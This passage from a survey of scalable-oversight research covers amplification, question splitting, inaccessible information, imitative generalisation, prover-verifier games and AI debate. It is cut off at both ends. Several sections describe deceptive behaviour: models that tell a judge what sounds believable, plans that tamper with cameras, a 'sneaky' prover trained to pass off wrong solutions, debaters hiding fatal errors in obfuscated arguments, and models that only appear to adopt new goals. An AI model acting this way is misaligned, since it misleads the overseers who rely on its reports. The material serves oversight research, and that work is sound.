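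pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million times and needs only slightly more than three samples per node on average. The 40-node tree would then almost always be right, and the 88,573-node tree would be right about 91 per cent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used this rule to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. Their system made more than a million moves without an error, and small models were good enough.

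Voting can therefore correct random errors with fairly little extra computation, but it doesn't correct errors that the copies share. If the right answer comes up 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60, the same vote chooses correctly only 23 per cent of the time. The puzzle also breaks naturally into single moves, which Meyerson and colleagues took as given, whereas in amplification someone has to find the steps.

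### Amplification against training on correct answers

The 2018 paper contains the most direct measurement of amplification's capability cost. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five artificial tasks with known answers:

- working out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items has been applied many times
- evaluating a variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another
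- adding up a function's values over every input that matches a pattern
- finding the shortest route through a network
- tracing a point in a branching network to the label of the branch it belongs to.

Each task splits naturally into smaller questions. To find where an item lands after 40 shuffles, for instance, one can ask where it lands after 20, then where an item in that position lands after another 20. A short program did the splitting instead of a person, and the system could look up basic facts, such as the effect of a single shuffle.

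Amplification learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary supervised learning from the correct answers. It needed somewhat more training steps, and about twice as much computation per question because it had to generate the answers it learned from. Generating them in parallel kept the total training time the same. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 splits (for the linked definitions) and 24,000 (for the shortest route).

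This is good evidence that the loop is stable and that its overhead can be small, but the more worrying losses could not occur in these tasks. The program always split questions correctly, so a perfect learner would have lost nothing by learning from it. The model learned by imitation, so training did not encourage it to look for a judge's mistakes. The experiment therefore measures only the loss from less efficient learning. Christiano and colleagues say it provides no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

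### Splitting a novel

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). A fixed procedure cut each book into chunks. The model summarised each chunk, then summarised the joined summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote and compared summaries at each stage, judging them only against the text the model had been given. Nobody had to read a whole novel to produce training data, and each example would have been more than 50 times as expensive if they had.

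For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books that were new to the model, and rated summaries out of 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15 per cent a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events.

Some of the failures came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with a mystery, where a detail matters only in light of the ending, or with a resentment that builds through incidents too small to mention in any chapter summary. More training on the same chunks wouldn't supply the missing context.

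Errors also built up between levels. Whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than any individual step, and training on the full tree did no better than training on its first branch alone.

The experiment doesn't measure the capability cost, because nobody trained a model on judgements of whole books for comparison. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, so it had to work through a novel in pieces. Many current models could process most novels whole, which would make the comparison much easier to run.

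Ought, a research organisation, studied whether people can answer hard questions by splitting them into smaller parts, an approach it called "factored cognition". In one exercise, programmers took short turns at a coding problem, each seeing only the code and notes left by earlier programmers. Citing Ought's work, Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that how far natural tasks can be split was an open question.

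### What isolation costs

Splitting a question can reduce accuracy because the subquestions are badly chosen, or because whoever answers them can't see the rest of the problem. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues came close to separating these effects in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They gave an Anthropic language model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and varied how it reasoned.

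When the model reasoned step by step in one text, it got 86.0 per cent right. When it wrote subquestions and answered them, still in one text, it got 85.6 per cent. When separate copies answered the subquestions without seeing the original question, accuracy fell to 81.8 per cent. With worked examples in the prompt but no reasoning, the model got 79.7 per cent.

So putting the reasoning into subquestions lowered accuracy by almost nothing, but isolating the copies lowered it by nearly four points. On elementary science questions, the isolated copies scored 85.7 per cent, below the 88.0 per cent the model got with no reasoning. These questions are far easier than those amplification is meant for, and the researchers only prompted the model and did not train it. A model trained to write self-contained subquestions might lose less accuracy.

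Isolation also made the model harder to mislead. When the researchers added something misleading to the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with isolated copies and by 11.3 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When they inserted mistakes into the written reasoning, the model that used isolated copies changed its final answer much more often, which suggests that it was using that reasoning. A developer who wants to check how a model reached its answer might well accept a loss of four points in exchange.

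### Models that choose their own splits

Recent systems split up their own work without human help. In *Recursive Language Models*, by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), the model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends them to helper models and combines the results, so it doesn't have to read the whole input itself. The helpers can also use helpers. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model sees only the subproblem it is working on and returns only the answer to the level above.

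Splitting a task can help a lot when it is too big to handle at once. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could handle the list through code but had no helpers, 58.0 with one level of helpers and 76.0 with three. The average cost per question rose from $0.16 for GPT-5 alone to $0.39 with three levels. But more than half of the gain came from the code, and the test has only 20 questions.

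Deeper trees often hurt the performance of a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder. On questions about large collections of code, its score fell from 66 with no helpers to 44 with three levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's frequent programming errors, which spread through the tree when the helpers make them too.

They also tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of linked parts. The figures below are the percentages solved.

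| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Choosing its own splits | With hints on how to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

The gains in logic and chess may come in large part from the model's ability to run code. The results in mathematics and computer science are more informative, because in those subjects the same model with the same tools did far worse than GPT-5.2 alone until someone told it how to divide the problem.

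Developers who train on the goal can also use splitting. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained a small model to split its work by rewarding it for correct answers. These developers can split questions only where it helps, whereas amplification has to split every question the human can't answer alone, because its training signal comes from the splits. Amplification's capability cost therefore depends on the questions that are better answered without splitting.

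### Do short thoughts add up to expert thought?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that chains of short human thoughts can match an expert's thinking. A physicist draws on what she learned in years of practice, much of which she could not write down. A helper with an hour and a page of notes lacks that knowledge, and it isn't obvious that adding more helpers makes up for this.

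Christiano and colleagues reply that organisations often do much better than any of their members, and that copies of a model should be easier to organise than people. The copies have no conflicting goals, and they can work one after another when a task won't divide into parallel jobs. Most importantly, the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model can still learn from the group's better work. Gains of 10 per cent a round would multiply performance more than tenfold in 25 rounds if training kept all of each gain and the next round could always add another, but that is a big assumption given how errors build up.

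*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) offers a mathematical reply, a proof that any problem a computer can solve can be split recursively. A model that can work with an amount of text S at a time can use recursion to solve problems that need a number of steps exponential in S. Without recursion, it would need to work with exponentially more text at once.

The proof counters the claim that some problems can't be split, but it doesn't help amplification much. It allows steps as small as single computer operations. People could carry out such steps by hand without knowing what the program was doing, and the answer would reflect the program rather than their judgement. Amplification needs splits whose parts people understand, and the proof does not guarantee that such splits exist.

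John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that splitting a problem well is often the hardest part of solving it, because someone who knows where it divides into nearly independent parts already understands most of it. He thinks large bureaucracies and exercises like Ought's give little reason for optimism. The GPT-5.2 results fit his view, since hints about the split raised the mathematics score from 5.6 to 32.0 per cent.

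Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated enough model could also help find the subquestions. They argue that splitting a task with the model's help must be easier than solving it without that help. Even if this is true, the split can still lead to a bad answer. For example, splitting the billing job into separate questions about payments and refunds might miss a fault that appears only when a customer gets a refund halfway through a payment.

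According to Hubinger, imitative amplification will be performance-competitive if a person can always break a task she can't do into easier ones. Only the trained people who supply the data need to be able to do this. The method will fail if the important tasks need intuitive flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce.

One could try to replace insight with search. If a solution consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, a tree can try every combination, but there are about a trillion. AlphaZero dealt with the same problem by learning to estimate which moves were promising and ignoring the rest. A model trained by amplification could likewise learn to answer "How likely is a solution that starts this way to work?", and the engineer could ask this before exploring a branch. That works when an insight amounts to a good estimate of which branch to try. When the insight is a new way of looking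 at the problem, it is harder to see what she should ask, since she can't ask the model to apply a rule of thumb that neither she nor the model can express. This is part of a wider problem with knowledge that exists only in a model's weights.

### Kokotajlo's dilemma

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different worry about safety schemes built on today's methods in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. He conjectures that the most capable AI will need the best algorithms, training objectives and data, and that a system without any one of these will be much less competitive. A developer who wants to use amplification then has two options.

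A developer can train a model from scratch on amplification's own tasks, but the model will be weaker because she gives up the best objectives and data. Or she can train the most capable model she can by the usual methods and then retrain it for amplification. By then the model may already have other goals, and it may only behave as if it had adopted the new ones.

Some participants in the discussion reject the conjecture. They argue that language contains enough structure to teach all the high-level thinking people want, and that a system that learns only from language would do worse mainly on less important tasks, such as fine motor control. Another participant proposes training for both purposes at once, so that a capable agent and a model that answers questions about what the agent knows improve together. This should sacrifice less capability than retraining later, because the question-answering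 model can use everything the agent learns. The proponent accepts that it is an empirical question whether the combined training would take only slightly more resources.

Kokotajlo later softened his claim. The dilemma doesn't arise if the most capable AI isn't an agent with goals, and he eventually concluded that models trained only to predict text had turned out mostly fine in this respect. But developers now train their strongest models further with reinforcement learning, often on long tasks where the model acts as an agent. The dilemma returns to the extent that this extra training makes the models competitive.

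Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, judged that developers could have amplification ready reasonably soon, but that it would do less well on cost and performance. He called these judgements "mere hot takes". He thought the importance of these weaknesses would depend on the kind of race. If the first AI system to reach a certain level quickly improves itself beyond all rivals, being ready early matters most, and he thought amplification could reach that level. If AI systems take over the economy gradually over several decades, he expected the cheapest and most capable designs to win and an early start to count for very little.

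## When the model knows things it cannot explain

Splitting a question into parts helps a judge only if someone can put the parts into words. A neural network can make good predictions from patterns that nobody has stated, and a judge who needs to see reasons for an answer can't reward one that rests on those patterns.

Suppose a drug company has trained a network on laboratory results for a million molecules. Given a new molecule, the network predicts whether it will kill liver cells in a dish, and it is right 90 per cent of the time. Nobody can explain a prediction except by listing several million multiplications. The company's toxicologist, who relies on arguments she can check, is right 75 per cent of the time. If the company trains a new system to give only the answers that her arguments support, the system will be 15 points less accurate than the network, however well it learns. This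 is the gap between G and B in the billing example.

She could look at the network's record instead of its reasons. If its predictions have been right for 90 per cent of thousands of molecules it had never seen, she has an excellent reason to trust the next one. Christiano agrees that a good judge may rely on an intuition because it works, so in this case the company can avoid the loss by letting her trust the network on its record.

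Cases with no record of outcomes are harder. The company cares less about cells in a dish than about whether patients who take a drug for 20 years will fall ill. The network's knowledge of how molecules damage cells may well help predict this, but nobody has 20 years of results to test its predictions against.

### Information that nobody can check

Christiano calls this kind of knowledge "inaccessible information". Information is accessible if people can check it directly, at least once during training, or if a model that learns to report checkable facts also reports it correctly. For example, a network trained on what a molecule does in a day, a week and a month might also be right about what it does in a year, though Christiano is unsure how far such transfer goes. Everything else is inaccessible, even if the network uses it. His example is a model that predicts what a person called Alice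 will say. The model probably represents what she is thinking, because that helps to predict her words, but its training does not reward it for describing her thoughts.

The company could ask the network about long-term harm anyway, and reward answers that seem plausible and consistent. Christiano worries that two very different models would do equally well. One reports its best estimate of the harm, and the other predicts which answer the toxicologist will find most believable. Their answers match wherever she can check, and the second model may be simpler to learn because it doesn't need to translate its chemistry into words. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats a version of this as a central problem in alignment. In its example, a model predicts what cameras will show, and some plans look good only because they tamper with the cameras.

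Training on proxies for human judgement can make an AI system less capable even if no model misleads anyone. An agent that reasons directly about a goal can use everything it has learned, while one that reasons about what a person would conclude can use only the knowledge that would affect that conclusion. Christiano compares the second agent to a company that makes every decision by running trials on whatever is easy to measure. Its code would become unmaintainable and its customers would lose patience, because the trials would measure neither problem. He expects that people who rely on checkable proxies could lose to AI systems that plan with everything they know. He therefore thought it implausible that amplification or debate alone could be enough as AI systems become more capable.

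### What the judge would have to know

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define how much a judge with helpers must know to avoid this problem. His condition, "ascription universality", is roughly that the judge and her helpers are better informed than the model's computation about everything the computation could be said to believe.

We can find out what the helped judge believes by asking her, but a network's beliefs are harder to determine. We might assume that the network is trying to predict cell damage and work out what it would have to believe for its outputs to make sense, or we might look at which facts its outputs depend on. Different methods attribute different beliefs to the network, and Christiano wants the judge to be better informed than the network would be under any of these attributions.

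He defines "better informed" from the point of view of an observer. Let X be some quantity, such as the chance that a drug harms patients in the long run, and let J be the judge's estimate of it. The judge dominates the network if, for any simple fact I about what the two of them believe,

E[X | I] = E[J | I],

where E is the observer's expectation. Suppose the observer hears that the judge puts the risk at 5 per cent and the network puts it at 40. If the judge dominates, the observer also settles on 5 per cent, because she has already allowed for whatever lay behind the network's figure. If the observer would move to 20 per cent, the network has information that she lacks.

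No fixed judge can dominate every network, so the debate or the tree of helpers has to grow with the network. Christiano hopes that the judge, with this help, need be only slightly more powerful than the network she judges, much as a general-purpose computer can run any program with a modest slowdown. If he is right, these methods need only some extra computation, but if no amount of help is enough, some capabilities will be out of their reach.

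The difficulty depends on how the network makes its predictions. If it applies rules, such as "molecules with this group turn into something reactive in the liver", then HCH, the tree of humans, could test the rules on the same data, conclude that they are probably true, and use them to reach the same predictions. If the network instead simulates the molecule atom by atom, HCH could confirm that the simulation predicts well but would still have to work out which movements of atoms amount to a damaged liver. Christiano suggests that HCH might search for hypotheses that link atomic movements to liver damage and test them against known facts. He lists several practical designs, including debaters trained jointly with the network, but thinks none is likely to be universal without some further mechanism.

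### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu tests the idea on the case of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights. A friend once gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a number written as fractions nested inside one another, that solved the puzzle for a whole class of streets. He said that he knew at once the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

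Anyone can check the solution that, on a street of 288 houses, the house numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706, but the check doesn't show how Ramanujan saw the general answer. Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, and mathematicians have now proved nearly all of the roughly 3,900 he left. But Zhu sees no reason to think that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind them, because no mathematician since has thought in the same way.

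The imitation version of amplification therefore cannot produce a result that only a Ramanujan would think of, but the approval version could, because its judge only has to check a proof. The toxicity network's predictions are harder to check than Ramanujan's results, because nobody can prove that a molecule is safe.

One participant in the discussion guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer an AI system that reasoned like Ramanujan, and doubted that this would take only a small multiple of the effort of running the system, as Christiano had assumed. Working out why a convoluted algorithm succeeds might take vastly more. Christiano replied that the judge needs to know the facts that the model knows, but doesn't need to understand everything it does. Fitting a straight line to data is much easier than choosing the line by hand, yet the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that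 the person lacks.

He also argued that a judge could extend a good record to claims she can't check, if "this method gives true answers" was more plausible to begin with than "this method gives true answers only where I can check". But the record can't help her choose between the two, because both predict it equally well:

P(true everywhere | record) / P(true where checked | record) = P(true everywhere) / P(true where checked).

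If the toxicologist starts with odds of 20 to 1, a million correct predictions leave them unchanged. Those odds may be good enough for choosing which molecule to test next, but they are much less reassuring in a scheme that builds many such judgements on one another. Christiano thinks the second hypothesis becomes catastrophic only if the method is working to exploit her trust.

### Learning a description that people can use

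Christiano proposed a remedy called "learning the prior" about a month after he set out the problem of inaccessible information. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Developers search for a human-readable description of the data, instead of training a network and then trying to extract its knowledge. People then use the description to answer new questions.

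The proposal starts from a weakness in ordinary training, which is that many patterns fit any set of data, and which one a network learns depends on quirks of the network and the training method. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports Christiano's view that this built-in preference, or "prior", fails to capture what people believe. In Barnes's example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs is standing on snow. The rule "white pixels in the lower half of the picture" then identifies huskies as accurately as "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", but it fails on a husky standing on grass.

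The toxicity data could have the same fault. If all the toxic molecules came from a study of pesticides and contained chlorine, the network might learn that chlorine is toxic. A chemist would instead look for a reactive group that could damage the liver. Imitative generalisation would use the chemist's sense of what is plausible.

1. Developers ask people how plausible various written descriptions of toxicity are, and train a model to predict their answers.
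2. They ask people how likely a given molecule is to be toxic if a given description is true, and train a model to predict those answers as well.
3. They search for the description z that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z). Here P(z) is the plausibility of the description, and the sum runs over every molecule x in the data with its known result y. As the search reaches new kinds of description, they collect more human answers to keep both models accurate.
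4. People read the winning description and use it to judge a sample of new molecules. A final model learns to imitate them and judges the rest.

The models only imitate people, and only on the kinds of question they were trained on. People apply what they learned from the old data to the new molecules.

Suppose people find the reactive-group description 50 times as plausible as the chlorine one. If both fit the data equally well, the reactive-group description wins. But if the chlorine description gives the correct result a probability 1 per cent higher on each of 1,000 molecules, its total fit is better by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, which far outweighs the factor of 50. Human judgements of plausibility therefore matter mainly when the descriptions fit the data about equally well.

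A simpler scheme than imitative generalisation would reward a network for correct predictions and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but the explanation might have nothing to do with how the network made the prediction. In imitative generalisation, people use the description to make the predictions, so an empty description scores badly.

### What the description would cost

If the method worked, it could beat ordinary training on new kinds of molecule, because the ordinary network might have learned the wrong pattern. The drawback would be having to find and use the description.

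Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights by following a gradient, a calculation of which small changes would improve the fit. A long text has no such gradient, so searching for a good one is much harder. Barnes suggests that people could propose descriptions and a model could learn to imitate their proposals. Christiano wrote that the method is competitive only if the whole search is nearly as easy as fitting a network to the data, but that it looks harder. Developers also have to train the models that predict people's judgements, and retrain them as the search proceeds.

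A complete description might be trillions of words long. Christiano suggests that a second model could produce any part of it on request, while amplification or debate helps people find the parts that matter. The method would then also have the drawbacks of amplification or debate. Without that help, the method would not even match a person who had spent years practising on the data, because its users would only have read some notes.

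The description may also be impossible to write. People recognise dog breeds partly through unconscious habits of seeing, and Barnes points out that teaching the breeds in words is probably much harder than showing examples. Pictures would help with dog breeds, but it is less clear what would help someone understand how proteins fold.

One alternative is to let the description include a network, with notes that explain what its parts detect. The toxicologist could then run the network without understanding all of it. She could reject a note that one part responds to a particular reactive group, for instance, if that part had an implausible effect on the final prediction. Nobody knows what notes would give her access to everything such a network contains. Christiano later came to think that a competitive description would have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network, and conceded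 that this might only restate the original problem. Barnes calls the method a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and neither of them estimates how much capability it would sacrifice.

### The price of solutions that people can check

Researchers have measured a milder form of the problem in mathematics, where every correct answer has a checkable argument but the model may not write it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school-level word problems. They wanted legible solutions, meaning ones easy enough to follow that a reader would spot any mistake.

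For comparison, they first trained a model on the goal itself, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer. It solved each problem in several ways, and late in training much of what it wrote was unintelligible.

They then trained models in a game between a strong "prover", which writes solutions, and a weak "verifier", which estimates whether they are correct. In the main experiments, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Each round began with the verifier learning to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then played two roles, earning reward in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The sneaky solutions went into the verifier's training data for the next round,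 so the same trick became less likely to work again.

The helpful prover reached about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only on correctness (Kim and Lee, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, 2026). OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes the same result as half of the improvement from training only on correctness. Together, these figures imply that the starting model was about 40 per cent accurate.

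Kirchner and colleagues also gave solutions to human checkers, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. The checkers could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and made nearly twice as many errors with solutions from the correctness-only model, and their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong. They became faster and more accurate each round with the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end did as well as they had with the starting model. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge in later rounds, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

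The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced inaccurate provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When it was as large as the prover, the prover could reach high accuracy, but its solutions were still hard to follow.

A loss of 20 points is large, but Kirchner and colleagues think legibility may require a smaller one. Their models had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text, so the pressure to be clear could have interfered with their reasoning. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible. But the reward depended on known answers as well as on the verifier, so a developer who has only the judge's opinion might lose more.

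### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason in any way and training a second to turn the result into a clear proof. Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a "solver" only to get correct answers, froze it, and trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. They penalised the translator if its final answer differed from the solver's.

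On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the translator 56.9 per cent, a difference of one problem. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game got 22.3 per cent. The untrained model had scored 9.6 per cent, so the ordinary game kept about 27 per cent of the solver's improvement and the translator kept nearly all of it. The translator still adds overhead, because a second model has to write a second text whenever someone wants to check an answer.

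Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They saw the texts become shorter and more structured, but that doesn't show that checkers would make fewer mistakes. They also acknowledge that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its poor score.

A translator leaves the solver's own reasoning as hard to read as before. This matters to developers who want to read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, because a valid proof shows that the answer is right without showing how the model found it. Training the reasoning itself to be readable can lower performance somewhat. In training its 2025 R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for reasoning in a single language, because an earlier version had mixed several, and reported that this slightly lowered performance. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on the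 reasoning may also make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

All of these experiments use problems whose answers people can justify in words. Kirchner and colleagues give face recognition as an example of a judgement people can't justify this way, since most people can recognise a friend but can't explain to a stranger how they do it. The same may be true of the toxicity network's predictions. A translator can turn a messy proof into a clear one, but there may be no proof to translate if the network's prediction rests on thousands of faint patterns.

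## What a debate can settle, and what it costs to run

A tree of subquestions takes a lot of work because someone has to answer every one. In a debate, two models argue about which part of the tree is wrong, and the judge checks only the part they end up disputing. This might let her judge arguments far too long for her to read. But debate works only if the debaters can find the weak point in an argument and can learn which arguments will persuade her.

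### One path through the tree

Suppose one model, the proposer, claims it is safe to rewrite the billing company's database code. It supports this with three smaller claims, including that no other program reads the old tables. The opponent picks the claim it thinks is false, the proposer supports that claim with three more, and so on. In the tree of 88,573 questions described earlier, 10 picks lead from the top to a single question at the bottom, the only one the engineer has to answer.

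If the top claim is false, either it doesn't follow from the three below it, which the opponent can point out, or at least one of the three is also false. An opponent that can recognise false claims can therefore trace the error down to the lowest level. If the proposer has made only true claims, every path ends at a true claim and the opponent loses. The engineer can trust the result because a strong opponent would have led her to any error.

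Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither debater mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. A debater that switched to Hawaii halfway through would lose, because it would be admitting that its first answer was not the best. The debate ends when one side thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

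### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out how far debate could widen the range of questions a judge can settle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists usually treat such algorithms as practical.

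A judge who works alone can answer the questions in a class called P. If a model proposes answers and she only checks them, she can settle the questions in NP, such as whether a school can draw up a timetable with no clashes. Each further objection or reply may extend her reach again. In a debate about a question q, the proposer can force a win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, the proposer has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies (x₁), the proposer has a further statement x₂, and so on, after which the judge rules for the proposer. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

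For example, suppose the proposer states how many prime numbers there are below one million. It must also say how many of them are below 500,000. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one of the two halves is wrong, and the opponent says which. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For the roughly 10³⁰ numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, 100 rounds are enough.

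The judge doesn't need to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a circuit of s logic gates that computes a yes-or-no answer. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent names one that is wrong. The judge reads the name of that gate, its output and its two inputs, about log₂ s + 3 bits in total. For a million gates that is 23 bits, although the proposer has to write down a million.

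These results assume that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge always judges the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in that class. The analogy makes them hope that capability could depend only on the models and their training, not on the judge's supervision. If so, using a judge would not lower the best performance a model could reach.

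Human judges may not be good enough for debate to work. Irving and colleagues worry that people will side with false statements they already believe. The debaters may also disagree about something the judge doesn't understand, such as whether a lemma on page 1,729 of a proof is correct. They would then have to continue until they reached a step simple enough for the judge to check without knowing what the terms meant.

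Some questions would need a longer debate than anyone can run. Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by admitting this and defending the admission. For example, in a debate about who will win a game of Go, one side could claim that 100 moves won't settle it, and prove this by surviving for 100 moves. Such a system is honest but less capable than one that knows the answer and can give it. If judges accept these admissions too easily, developers would notice because the system will become useless, but they might not notice a debater that guesses when it should admit ignorance.

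### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found several problems and changed the rules to fix them, but they had no solution to the "obfuscated argument" problem, in which a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They thought this might be an important limitation of both debate and amplification.

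*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. A proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the possible factors into three ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows this is wrong, because the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But to pick a range that contains a factor, the opponent would have to know roughly where one is, and there is no known fast way to find out. The proposer doesn't know either, so it can make the argument without hiding anything.

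If the opponent has to guess, it will rarely catch the error. In a tree with three branches at each of 10 levels and one false claim at the bottom, random picks reach that claim in one of every 59,049 (3¹⁰) debates on average. Training would teach the opponent almost nothing, because the debates would almost never expose the false claim.

In the prime-number case, the opponent could show the judge the result of the test, but sometimes its doubt rests on something it can't demonstrate. For example, it might have learned from thousands of similar projects that rewrites of this kind usually go wrong, while the proposer has given 59,049 detailed reasons why this one won't.

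The engineer then has no good rule for deciding which arguments to accept. If she accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, she will accept false ones that are too large for the debaters to search. If she rejects every argument that large, she will also reject true ones, and the company will lose the model's correct answers that depend on them. The second rule is safer, but it reduces capability even if both debaters are honest.

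### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make the proposer write out every step of its argument, so that the opponent can check them all. The opponent then names a step that it thinks is wrong, and people judge only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies this method to tasks that a person could check in full, given enough time.

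If the task takes T steps, an honest debater needs to do work proportional to at most T log T, which is not much more than doing the task itself. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. An honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because any flaw must be in one of the written steps.

But such an argument must exist, and the proposer must be able to write it. For a software change, the proposer would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's reasoning may be short even when the version people can check is far too long to produce. If the checkable version grew as the cube of the model's reasoning, 1,000 steps would become a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do about conclusions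 that have no checkable argument of manageable length, and the toxicity network's predictions may be among them.

Human judgement is also uncertain, and checking it can take many people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer reviews the literature, leaves out one study, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If the opponent objects, the developers ask people about the study and check whether the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

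The number of answers they need grows with K², where K measures how much the final conclusion can change when such proportions change slightly. Even with K = 1, the published protocol checks the proportion to within 1/600 and requires about 20 million answers. An ordinary survey would need about 260,000 for that precision. These numbers were chosen to make a proof work, and a practical version could probably be less strict, but the number of judgements can be enormous even when it doesn't grow with the task. If K grows as fast as the square root of T, the saving in human judgements disappears.

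This version of debate also takes more compute to use. Irving and colleagues expected developers to be able to use the proposer's opening answer without a debate. In the 2023 scheme, the opponent still looks for flaws whenever someone uses the system, although no human has to judge them. If reading an argument takes as much compute as writing it, the opponent doubles the compute needed to run the system, which is a tax of 100 per cent in Leike's terms. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies ways to check the same kind of computation with only one model, which would save the opponent's compute.

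### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) aims to keep debates short without requiring the opponent to find the flaw. The opponent only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The proposer answers the question, and the opponent gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The proposer supports its answer with q smaller claims, and the opponent gives probabilities for those.
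3. The proposer picks a smaller claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The proposer earns a reward by correctly predicting how the probability the opponent gives a claim will disagree with the probabilities it gives the supporting claims, or with the human judgement at the end. The opponent loses the same amount.

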